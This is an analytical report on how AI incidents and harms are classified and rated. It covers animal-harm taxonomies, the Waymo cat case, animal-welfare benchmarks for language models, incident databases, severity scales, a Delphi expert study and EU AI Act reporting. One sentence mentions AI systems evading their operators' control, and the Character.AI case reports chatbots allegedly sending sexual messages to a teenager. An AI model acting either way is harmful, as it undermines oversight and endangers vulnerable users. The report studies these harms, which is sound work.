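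A second list, ENTITY7, sorts who or what can be harmed into seven groups: individual humans, communities, institutions, non-human lifeforms, natural systems, built things such as roads and software, and abstract goods such as public trust. At the marsh, a coder could enter the voles as animals, the marsh as an aquatic ecosystem and the villagers as a community. This is an improvement because the harm category no longer determines which victims a coder can record.

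Khan and Prithula's taxonomy and Coghlan and Parker's five categories don't fit together perfectly. The taxonomy lists bodily injury as a type of harm to humans, so a starving vole, a frightened horse and a caged hen would all have to go under "harm to animals". But Khan and Prithula allow new subtypes at the lower levels, and the five categories would be good candidates.

### Do eleven ethical theories support it?

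Khan and Prithula also claim that 11 major ethical theories support their categories. These include utilitarianism (which judges actions by their consequences for welfare), deontology (which judges them by duties) and natural law theory. They rate each theory's support for each category as direct, indirect, conditional or neutral. The published averages are consistent with scoring these ratings as 3, 2, 1 and 0.

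For environmental harm, six theories have a direct rating and five a conditional one. The average is

(6 × 3 + 5 × 1) / 11 = 23 / 11 ≈ 2.09

Environmental harm meets the criteria for "strong consensus", which are an average of at least 2.0 and a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance were involved.

The statistical test adds very little. The published t-value, 6.64, is what one gets by dividing the average by its standard error:

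t = 2.091 / (1.045 / √11) ≈ 6.64

This tests whether the average differs from zero, which stands for neutral. None of the 11 theories has a neutral rating for any of the 11 categories, so every average had to be above zero. The test also treats the theories as a random sample, but Khan and Prithula chose them deliberately, so its p-value can't show that moral philosophy as a whole supports the taxonomy.

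There are reasonable arguments for raising some ratings and lowering others, and changing even one can change the consensus label. Deontology has a direct rating for environmental harm, but Immanuel Kant, the best-known deontologist, thought that cruelty to animals was wrong only because it made cruelty to people more likely. An indirect rating for deontology would lower the average to exactly 2.0, and a conditional one would lower it to 1.91, which counts only as "moderate consensus". Other philosophers argue that animals have rights. Changing the rating for rights-based ethics from conditional to direct would raise the average to 2.27.

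The ratings also don't show how much support there is for counting harm to animals, because each covers a whole category. A theory could condemn river pollution only because people drink the water. When Khan and Prithula match each theory with the victims it emphasises most, animals appear only under natural law theory, which gives conditional support to counting environmental harm. The ratings are a useful reminder that people can object to the same pollution for different reasons, but they don't show which of the three grounds each theory accepts.

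### The cat in San Francisco

These choices affect how an incident is recorded. In October 2025, for example, a driverless Waymo taxi killed Kit Kat, a nine-year-old cat who lived at a grocery shop in San Francisco's Mission District. According to Waymo, he darted under the car as it was pulling away from a pickup. He died at an emergency clinic, and neighbours left flowers and candles outside the shop.

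At least two databases recorded the death of Kit Kat, a cat killed by a self-driving car in San Francisco. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1269* lists the harmed parties as Kit Kat, the general public of San Francisco and "animal life". A program also assigned the incident to the MIT subdomain for lack of capability or robustness, and coded the cause as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The MIT codes describe the car's failure, so only the list of harmed parties shows that an animal was harmed.

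The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has two entries on the death of Kit Kat, a cat killed by a Waymo car, and they describe different harms. The October entry, OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat* (2025), gives the harm type as psychological and lists the general public among those affected. Its AI-generated explanation treats the death as a harm to the community and to the shop's property. The December entry, OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025), groups Kit Kat with a dog that a Waymo car also killed. It gives the harm type as "Physical (death)", and its explanation refers to harm to a living being.

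| Scheme | How it records or would record Kit Kat's death | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, October entry | Psychological harm | Loss to people |
| OECD, December entry | Physical harm (death) | The cat's own welfare |
| AI Incident Database | Harm to Kit Kat, the public and animal life | The cat's welfare and the loss to people |
| Coghlan and Parker | Unintentional direct harm, unless the maker chose to accept such deaths | The cat's own welfare |
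| Khan and Prithula | Harm to animals, with an animal as the victim | The cat's own welfare |

The October explanation is closer to the OECD's definition of an incident, which mentions property and communities but not animals. The December explanation better describes what happened to Kit Kat, but the definition doesn't mention "a living being". Anyone counting the monitor's entries would also count his death twice.

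The ground matters because, if the car had crushed a stray cat that nobody knew, the case might not qualify as an incident under the October reasoning. The cat would have lost just as much, but it would have had no owner and no grieving neighbours. A severity scale written for human victims would have a similar problem, because it would count the cat's death only for its effect on people.

A stray would probably be missing from the databases anyway, because they rely heavily on news reports. Coghlan and Parker note that cars kill and injure millions of animals a year, but Kit Kat had seven reports in the AI Incident Database because people in the neighbourhood loved him. The number of animal deaths in such a database is therefore a poor guide to how many animals AI systems kill.

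Incident records need to include the cause as well as the victim. OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Dog in San Francisco While in Autonomous Mode* (2023) describes an earlier case in which the car detected a small dog but couldn't avoid it, even with a human safety operator on board. The December entry attributes Kit Kat's death to a failure to detect the cat under the car. Better sensors might have saved the cat but not the dog, which the car had already detected.

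### Testing language models

AI can also harm animals through what it tells people or buys for them. In *Governing AI's Impact on Nonhuman Animals*, Parker and Coghlan list chatbots and digital assistants as one of four areas where AI affects animals. The others are industrial farming, automated vehicles, and tools made for purposes such as conservation and animal healthcare. A chatbot might repeat prejudices about animals from its training data, or an assistant that does someone's shopping might choose eggs from caged hens.

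Researchers built the Animal Harm Assessment, later called the Animal Harm Benchmark, to measure the risk of harm to animals in text that language models write. They presented it at a 2025 conference, according to Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticises it for using single questions that make the ethical issue explicit. A model may give more thoughtful answers to a question that is clearly about animal welfare than to somebody who just wants to get rid of mice.

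A bad benchmark score is evidence of a hazard, as this report uses the term. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to deal with mice, and it recommends glue traps without mentioning any alternative. He buys one, and a mouse struggles in it for two days before dying. The benchmark can detect the bad advice, but the harm also depends on whether the man follows it and what he would have done otherwise.

A second benchmark has caused some confusion because it was also called the Animal Harm Benchmark until May 2026, when its developers renamed it ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment). Sentient Futures, one of the groups behind it, introduced it as version 2.0 of the original, but Inspect Evals' *ANIMA* documentation describes it as a separate benchmark with different questions, a different scoring system and a different team. Version 2.2 results under the old and new names can be compared with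 each other, but not with scores from the original benchmark.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes ANIMA as a set of 26 questions about 13 ethical dimensions. Some are directly about ethics, while others seem neutral but have consequences for animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh asked each model every question 30 times, for 780 answers per model. The overall score of their standard model had a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so it would change little if they repeated the test. But the 26 questions may still not represent the situations in which a model could harm animals.

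A precise score also has no obvious meaning. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* examines whether 0 on this second benchmark means the greatest risk and 1 the least, whether higher scores mean lower risk, and whether differences in score are proportional to differences in risk. If higher scores mean lower risk, that is enough to rank models. But unless the differences are proportional, nobody could say that an improvement from 0.4 to 0.6 prevents as much harm as one from 0.6 to 0.8.

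Newer benchmarks use more realistic situations. Luong and colleagues' MANTA includes animal welfare issues in everyday requests without pointing them out, then applies three rounds of scripted pressure. It measures whether a model raises the issue unprompted and whether it maintains its view when the user argues. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes another benchmark, SpeciesismBench, on which leading models recognised statements that discriminate against animals but rarely condemned them.

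A model that gives good answers may still act badly. It could write thoughtfully about bulls and then book bullfight tickets for a customer who asked for local entertainment. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* therefore tests models that can use tools, and *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. Tests of actions are closer to real harm than tests of opinions, though no animals are at risk in a simulation.

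### Non-human welfare in the EU Code

Tests like these could help developers follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The final version, from July 2025, includes "non-human welfare" among the examples that companies draw on when they list possible systemic risks. "The environment" is a separate example, whereas many taxonomies merge the two.

The effect may be small. The Code's five broad types of risk don't include risks to animals, so a company would probably have to treat animal suffering as a risk to society as a whole, and that risk would also have to meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Companies must always assess four risks in full, but non-human welfare isn't one of them. A company could consider it and reasonably conclude that it isn't systemic.

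The Code's rules for reporting serious incidents cover a person's death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, but they don't mention animals. If a farmer followed an AI model's advice and accidentally poisoned 10,000 hens, any report from the AI company would most likely describe the loss as damage to the farmer's property. The Code doesn't cover Kit Kat's death, because it applies to general-purpose models and a taxi's driving system is not one.

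### Harm to AI systems

AI systems are non-human too, but they are not living things in the ordinary sense, and it is uncertain whether any of them can suffer. Coghlan and Parker avoid the question by limiting their framework to non-sentient AI. The MIT repository has a subdomain for AI welfare and rights, in the same domain as system failures and dangerous capabilities. It fits awkwardly there because the other subdomains concern harm that AI systems might cause rather than suffer.

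An AI system could go in two places on Khan and Prithula's list of victims. The list puts software and algorithms among built things, and artificial lifeforms under "other lifeforms", near animals and plants. The choice matters if, for example, a company deletes a chatbot that customers depend on. The customers lose a service whether or not the chatbot can experience anything, but anyone who records a harm to the chatbot itself has to assume that it has interests.

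The MORU benchmark, which grew out of an earlier test of compassion towards humans, tests how models reason morally about humans and digital minds. A model's opinion about digital minds is not evidence that the model has a mind. Until there is better evidence, a database can record possible harm to AI systems in a separate field, so that it isn't added to the total for harm to animals, and state the assumption behind each entry.

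## Recording incidents and rating their severity

The databases describe Kit Kat's death differently because the editors and programs that recorded it made different choices. For every event, they decide whether to include it, which news reports describe it, who suffered harm, which domain it belongs to and how bad it was.

### From news report to record

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, builds the AI Incident Database from news articles and other public documents. Anyone can submit a report, and the collaborative also looks for new incidents itself. According to the AI Incident Database, a research assistant working on the first collection searched Google for key words from a list of links and read the promising results on the first three pages. The assistant left out hypothetical cases, academic cases and cases that had caused no real harm.

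The AI Incident Database now defines an incident more broadly, as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The editors don't check every factual claim, so a record shows that a source made an allegation, which may be wrong. They also have no fixed definition of AI. They add to their rules for accepting or rejecting reports as new cases come up, so they could treat two similar cases differently if the cases are several years apart.

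Each incident gets a number, and the editors file every report about it under that number. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database then had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. By May 2026, McGregor counted 6,173 reports.

Merging reports is easy when five newspapers cover one car crash, but harder when the reports describe separate, similar events. If a gang clones grandsons' voices to defraud 200 grandmothers of $9,000 each, an editor could record one incident with 200 victims and a loss of $1.8 million, or 200 incidents with a loss of $9,000 each. Both are defensible, but the first option makes the fraud look far more severe, and the second counts 200 frauds instead of one.

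The editors also name the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. A harmed party can be one person or a group of unspecified size, such as "warehouse workers".

### The CSET test for AI harm

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out a test for whether a harm counts as an AI harm. Hoffmann and Frase, who work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed the test while annotating about 100 incidents from the database. Their CSET AI Harm Framework requires four things: an entity that suffers, a harm or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm.

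The AI system doesn't have to be the only cause, but the link is direct only if removing the system or changing its behaviour would have prevented the harm. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase exclude this crash because the train's AI played no part in it. They include the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model had trouble recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians.

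They then divide harms into tangible ones, which other people can observe and verify, and intangible ones, which people usually can't observe directly. The tangible categories are:

- harm to physical health or safety
- financial loss
- damage to property
- damage to infrastructure
- damage to the environment.

The categories of intangible harm are detrimental content, differential treatment, and harm to human or civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. Users of the framework can add others, such as psychological harm.

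Annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call this a disappointment, while others would say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

The framework also separates actual harm from potential harm. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that fails to see a red light:

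| What happens next | Classification |
|---|---|
| The car injures a pedestrian | Harm event |
| A pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second | Near miss |
| The junction is empty | Harm issue, but not a near miss |

News reports often don't contain enough detail to tell whether an incident caused harm or was a near miss. According to the AI Incident Database, when CSET annotators coded 100 incidents with its first taxonomy, they found actual harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, while the other 44 were unclear. In their later taxonomy for the database, Hoffmann and Frase stopped separating actual from potential harm for intangible categories, partly because the reports were too vague.

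### Language models as coders

Manual coding is slow, and the number of incidents keeps growing. The MIT AI Incident Tracker therefore uses language models to code the incidents in the database. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how his original version worked:

1. A program sent all the reports on an incident to a version of the model Claude Sonnet. The model summarised the incident, listed the harms and chose an MIT domain, a subdomain and causal codes.
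2. In a separate request, the model received only the structured information about the harms and rated their severity. Mylius left out the journalists' commentary because it had contributed to wrong ratings.
3. The program stored the codes with a short justification for each and a rating of how confident the model was.

People still write the news stories and editors group them, but nobody routinely reviews the tracker's codes. Mylius added the severity ratings because the MIT domains describe types of risk and have no categories for deaths or financial losses. The ten areas he rates correspond to the CSET categories.

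His early spot checks suggested that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. On the five-point scale, two points can separate a nonfatal injury from a disaster that kills thousands. Errors were more common in areas such as civil rights, where a coder has to interpret a report's wording, than in areas with numbers.

A more careful test followed in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of codes. Eight language models coded the same incidents. For severity, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

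κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)² O_ij / Σ(i − j)² E_ij

Here O_ij is how often one rater chose level i and the other chose level j, and E_ij is how often that would happen by chance. Because the difference is squared, a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between levels 2 and 3. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

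The two reviewers' severity ratings agreed with a kappa of only 0.31, which is "fair" on the usual scale. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, matched or exceeded this figure.

This is weaker evidence for the models than it seems, because the team compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the reviewers' final codes, which favours the models. Suppose two reviewers disagree on four incidents out of ten, then discuss them and settle two in each reviewer's favour. Each reviewer now matches the final codes on eight incidents, although they matched each other on only six. A model that matches the final codes on seven would score above the human baseline of six, even though both reviewers matched the final codes more often.

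The models did worst at assigning systems to the EU AI Act's risk tiers, where four of the eight models agreed with the final codes less than chance would predict. The team then used Opus 4.6 to analyze the disagreements and suggest clearer instructions. With these, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications, but it was tested on the same ten incidents used to develop the instructions. A fair test needs incidents that were not used to write the instructions, and the MIT team plans to hold some back for this.

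Language models seem good enough to find incidents of a certain kind in a large collection. For a single case, it is better to check the rating against the reports, especially since the two humans agreed so poorly.

### Ten areas, five levels

To rate severity, a coder needs anchors, which are examples or numbers that define each level. The fullest published set comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. They adapted their scale from Hoffmann and Frase's categories and Mylius's severity levels. These are the anchors for four of the ten areas, slightly shortened:

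| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | None to $10,000 | None to slight irregularities or limited misinformation | None to minor, reversible damage |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Moderate damage, at least partly reversible |
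| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened democratic institutions | Long-term or severe damage, such as endangering a species |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | Widespread ecosystem collapse or irreversible habitat damage, such as a species' extinction |
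| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Devastation of a continent to global ecological collapse |

The other six areas are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy.

Some incidents are easy to rate on this scale. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019, which Hoffmann and Frase discuss because an automated system was involved, are level 4 for physical harm because they killed 346 people. A privacy breach is level 2 if it exposes identifiable data on 600 people and level 3 if it exposes such data on 600,000.

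### Faults in the scale

The severity scale by Saeri and colleagues has no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and it has the same gap for property damage. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion. When they tried the scale on six experts, they learned that this was too low, because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion. They decided against a sixth level because it would have made the survey harder to answer, but they could have extended the severe level to $100 billion. It would then have covered a thousandfold range of losses, which is still narrower than the ten-thousandfold range of deaths at that level.

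The top level also combines outcomes that this report keeps apart. A pandemic that kills two million people and one that kills everyone are both rated catastrophic, although humanity would recover from the first. The level also includes both a reversible global collapse of democracy and an irreversible lock-in. Adding a field for whether humanity could recover would solve this without changing the five levels.

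The levels also aren't equivalent across areas of harm. Level 4 starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. Level 5 starts just above a million deaths or at $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Treating these anchors as equivalent would value a life a tenth as much at level 5 as at level 4. Saeri and colleagues accept that their anchors may be unequal, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Mylius also doesn't claim that the levels are equivalent across areas.

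Measuring financial losses in absolute amounts doesn't account for what a loss means to the person who suffers it. The grandmother's $9,000 loss is below $10,000, so it counts as negligible on this scale, even if it was everything she had. Her fear and isolation can't be rated, because none of the scale's ten areas covers psychological harm.

The scale has no separate area for harm to animals. The extinction of the marsh voles would count as severe environmental damage, but the suffering of the 3,000 voles that starved wouldn't count. Kit Kat's death could only count as property damage worth less than $10,000, which is negligible on the scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their study probably undercounts risks to animals.

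Finally, level 1 covers both a small harm and no harm. If a database gives 1,000 incidents a 1 for financial loss, a reader can't tell how many of them cost anybody money.

### Coding a death linked to a chatbot

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on the app, that its chatbots had exchanged sexual messages with him, and that the company had failed to protect him when he wrote about suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

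The codes below apply the published definitions to the complaint. The tracker's own codes may differ.

| Step | Judgement | Reason, and the main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Incident | A boy died, and his mother alleges that an AI system contributed. The database doesn't require a court ruling |
| Merging | One record | The death, lawsuit and settlement belong to one episode. Deaths in other families need their own records |
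| Harmed parties | Sewell and his family | A coder could list only Sewell, but his family also suffered |
| CSET harm type | Tangible harm event | The death is certain, but the link to the chatbot is an allegation |
| Domain | Human-computer interaction: overreliance and unsafe use | The definition includes emotional dependence. Exposure to toxic content would fit the sexual messages |
| Cause | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | A coder who blames the app's design could choose human, unintentional, pre-deployment |
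| Physical harm | 3, substantial | One death falls in the range of 1 to 99 casualties |
| Toxic content | 2, minor | Sexual messages to a child are worse than the "moderately offensive" content at level 1, but the examples at level 2 affect thousands of people |
| Other eight areas | 1, negligible | The allegations above describe no clear harm in these areas |

The hardest judgement is whether the chatbot contributed to the death. Under Hoffmann and Frase's test, a coder has to decide whether Sewell would have died if the chatbot had not been involved or had answered differently, which nobody can know for certain. Requiring proof would exclude almost every suicide, but accepting any death of a chatbot user would include many coincidences, because chatbots have hundreds of millions of users and some would have killed themselves anyway. A reasonable middle course is to require reports of specific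 messages that plausibly affected the person's decision, and to label the link as alleged.

The tracker rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, so a coder also has to choose among these. A coder could call the death direct, since the messages went to Sewell himself, or indirect, since his own action came between the messages and his death. If the coder chooses indirect, anyone who counts only direct harms will miss the death.

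The rating of 3 is correct on this scale, but it would be the same if 99 children had died. The months of distress before his death have no separate rating. A record of this case should therefore include the rating, the number of deaths and a short description of what happened.

### 1,498 incidents

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, when the tracker held 1,498 incidents. Each incident had 30 severity ratings, one for each combination of the ten areas and the three kinds of link. For comparison, the last column below repeats each domain's share of the coded risks in the MIT repository.

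| Domain | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of repository risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 567 | 38% | 16% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% | 14% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% | 5% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% | 13% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% | 19% |

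Malicious actors account for much of the recent growth in recorded incidents. In an earlier set of automatic codes on the AI Incident Database's website, 283 of 988 incidents fall under malicious actors. The June 2026 total is 510 incidents higher, and malicious actors account for 284 of the increase (56%), assuming the program coded the older incidents the same way both times. Annotators called only four of CSET's first 100 incidents deliberate or expected. Cheap tools for faking voices and videos probably explain part of the change, and journalists' growing interest in deepfakes might too.

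Most ratings are low. For direct financial loss, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a 5. A 5 should mean a loss of at least $10 billion under the threshold that Saeri and colleagues first tried, and ten separate AI incidents of that size would be surprising. Some may be falls in a company's share price, which a model could easily misclassify as direct losses.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* describes a scale from 1 to 5, but the data also contain zeros. Giudici and colleagues treat a zero as no recorded harm for some of their calculations. Level 1 can also mean no harm, so an incident in which nobody lost money might be rated 0 or 1.

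The total changes as editors add cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now puts it at 1,600 and describes the trends as indicative, because reporting is voluntary and a systematic check of the codes is unfinished.

### What the counts miss

The figure of 24 for socioeconomic and environmental harm may be an undercount, because the database records only specific events or "traceable episodes", and many losses of this kind have no clear beginning. If a translation agency slowly gives more work to software, 300 translators may each lose a little income every month for three years, with no single event for a reporter to cover. CSET's test of a direct link would also be hard to apply, because some of the translators might have lost work to cheaper competitors anyway.

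Pollution is similar. A data centre can reduce a town's water supply over ten years while farms, factories and a drought also reduce it. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rated only one incident above negligible for direct environmental damage.

The tracker assigns each incident to only one domain, so jobs lost because of a biased model may be filed under discrimination and not counted in the socioeconomic total. The MIT team has suggested scoring how relevant every domain is to each incident, which would help.

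Reporting bias, the tendency for some harms to be reported more often than others, affects every domain. Hoffmann and Frase note that English-language articles made up more than 99% of the database's reports in March 2023, and that newsworthy harms are probably overrepresented. Problems that developers find before release rarely become public. Other harms go unreported because companies stay silent, as Abercrombie and colleagues describe, or because victims don't know that an AI system harmed them.

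A simple model shows how much this matters:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × chance that an incident gets recorded

If one in 1,000 incidents involving malicious actors reached the database, but only one in 100,000 socioeconomic and environmental incidents did, the 567 records would represent 567,000 incidents and the 24 records 2.4 million. These rates are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, so the order of the domains in the table could be wrong.

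Recorded incidents can also increase because reporting has improved. If a newspaper assigns a reporter to AI fraud, the number of recorded cases may double while the number of victims stays the same. To estimate how common a harm is, researchers need other sources, such as hospital records, employment statistics and surveys of fraud victims. Incident records are more useful for learning how a harm happens.

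No incident database can record human extinction, because nobody would be left to report it. A permanent authoritarian regime could also suppress reports of its own takeover. The absence of existential catastrophes from incident databases is therefore not evidence that such catastrophes are unlikely. A database can record smaller events that might be warning signs, such as an AI system evading its operators' control, but only if someone notices and reports them.

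### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

A legal duty to report could fill some of these gaps. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
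- serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident either meets the definition or doesn't, whereas Saeri and colleagues' scale has five levels. The two can give quite different answers:

| Event | Level on the Delphi scale | Serious incident under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies because of a faulty AI system | Substantial | Yes |
| A faulty system stops several hospitals from functioning for a day, and no patient suffers | Substantial | Probably not, because the disruption is reversible |
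| A trading program loses a bank $50 million | Substantial | Only if the loss counts as serious harm to property |
| A chatbot gives voters in one town the wrong election date | Negligible or minor | Only if this infringes obligations that protect fundamental rights |

The Act's definition suits a regulator who has to decide quickly whether to investigate, because a single death qualifies as a serious incident and the regulator doesn't need to compare it with a financial loss. The definition is much less useful for judging which of two serious incidents was worse.

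Companies don't always have to report an incident that meets the definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, once the Act's rules for those systems apply. They must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it has disrupted critical infrastructure. A death like Sewell's would meet the first criterion if the chatbot indirectly led to it, but a companion app is probably not a high-risk system under the Act. Its provider might therefore not have to report the death under Article 73, even if it accepted that the app had caused it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

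Most of the harms in the tracker would not reach regulators this way. According to TIME, the AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report only the most serious incidents. The grandmother's fraud is too small to qualify, and the translators' lost income did not come from a single incident that a company could report.

The Act's final definition also excludes near misses, covering only incidents that do lead to harm. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had included those that "might have led" to death or serious damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers voluntary reporting channels alongside thresholds for mandatory reporting. With a voluntary channel, the nurse who notices that the system has misranked a patient with a heart attack could report the error before the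 same mistake kills someone.

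## Comparing harms of different kinds

Suppose a city council can afford to prevent only one of three accidents. A clinic's chatbot may leak the medical files of 5,000 patients. A hospital model that misranks heart attacks may kill a 50-year-old woman. An AI system that runs a mining company's pumps may drain a marsh and starve the last 3,000 voles of a species.

The five-level severity scale orders harms within one area, such as privacy or physical harm, but a 3 in one area may be much worse than a 3 in another. The leak and the death are both level 3, and the loss of the marsh is level 4 because a species dies out. A council that took these numbers literally would save the marsh first and treat the woman's life as no more important than the files, which hardly anyone would accept.

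Ranking the three accidents therefore requires a further judgement. Researchers have tried asking experts for it and deriving it from existing ratings. Another option is to convert every harm into a common unit, such as dollars or years of healthy life.

### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 people from 37 countries to rate the 24 risks in the MIT repository. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

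The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. In the first round, the experts gave ratings and could explain them in writing. Before each later round, they saw how the others had answered, read the anonymous explanations, and could change their own ratings. This lets people correct a misunderstanding without deferring to a famous colleague. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

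For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over the five severity levels, according to how bad the harm was likely to be over the next five years. Someone might give fraud 5 points for negligible, 15 for minor, 40 for substantial, 30 for severe and 10 for catastrophic. That expert's average rating would be

0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.25

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

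| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentrated power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

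Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Pragmatic mitigations lowered every risk's average severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7%, but every risk still had at least a 5% chance, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each), and inequality and concentrated power (11% each).

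The gap between the scenarios is a poor estimate of what any particular policy would achieve. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of pragmatic mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary labels on AI-generated videos and another a strict licensing system. The risks with the highest starting figures could also fall the furthest.

### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means

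MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, lists "Many risks could have catastrophic outcomes" first among its findings. A harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of ten areas, for example with more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or a global loss of privacy. The 21.5% chance given for dangerous capabilities therefore covers catastrophic harm in any of these areas, not only deaths.

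Ordinary losses can reach the catastrophic threshold if they continue long enough. One panellist wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years, which is catastrophic on the scale even if no single event makes the news.

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The frameworks they cite come from dam safety, where a catastrophe is a flood that may drown the people downstream. Losing $100 billion to many small acts of discrimination is also serious, but it isn't obvious that the same limit should apply.

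It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap. If a company rushed out a model to beat a rival, and terrorists used the model to build a pathogen, one pandemic could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If nearly all the catastrophes the experts imagined overlapped as in the pandemic example, the overall chance could be close to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The experts did not estimate the overall chance, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer one.

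### Equal averages, unequal deaths

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same average severity, 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe differ by about five percentage points. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may come from who happened to be on each panel. But risks with the same average severity can differ much more than this in their chances of catastrophe.

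Suppose experts rate two risks, faulty medical software and an engineered pathogen, for physical harm alone. Counting deaths requires a typical number for each level of the scale, and the numbers here are invented but fit the scale.

| Level | Deaths assumed | Medical software | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 2. Minor | 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 3. Substantial | 50 | 60% | 10% |
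| 4. Severe | 10,000 | 20% | 30% |
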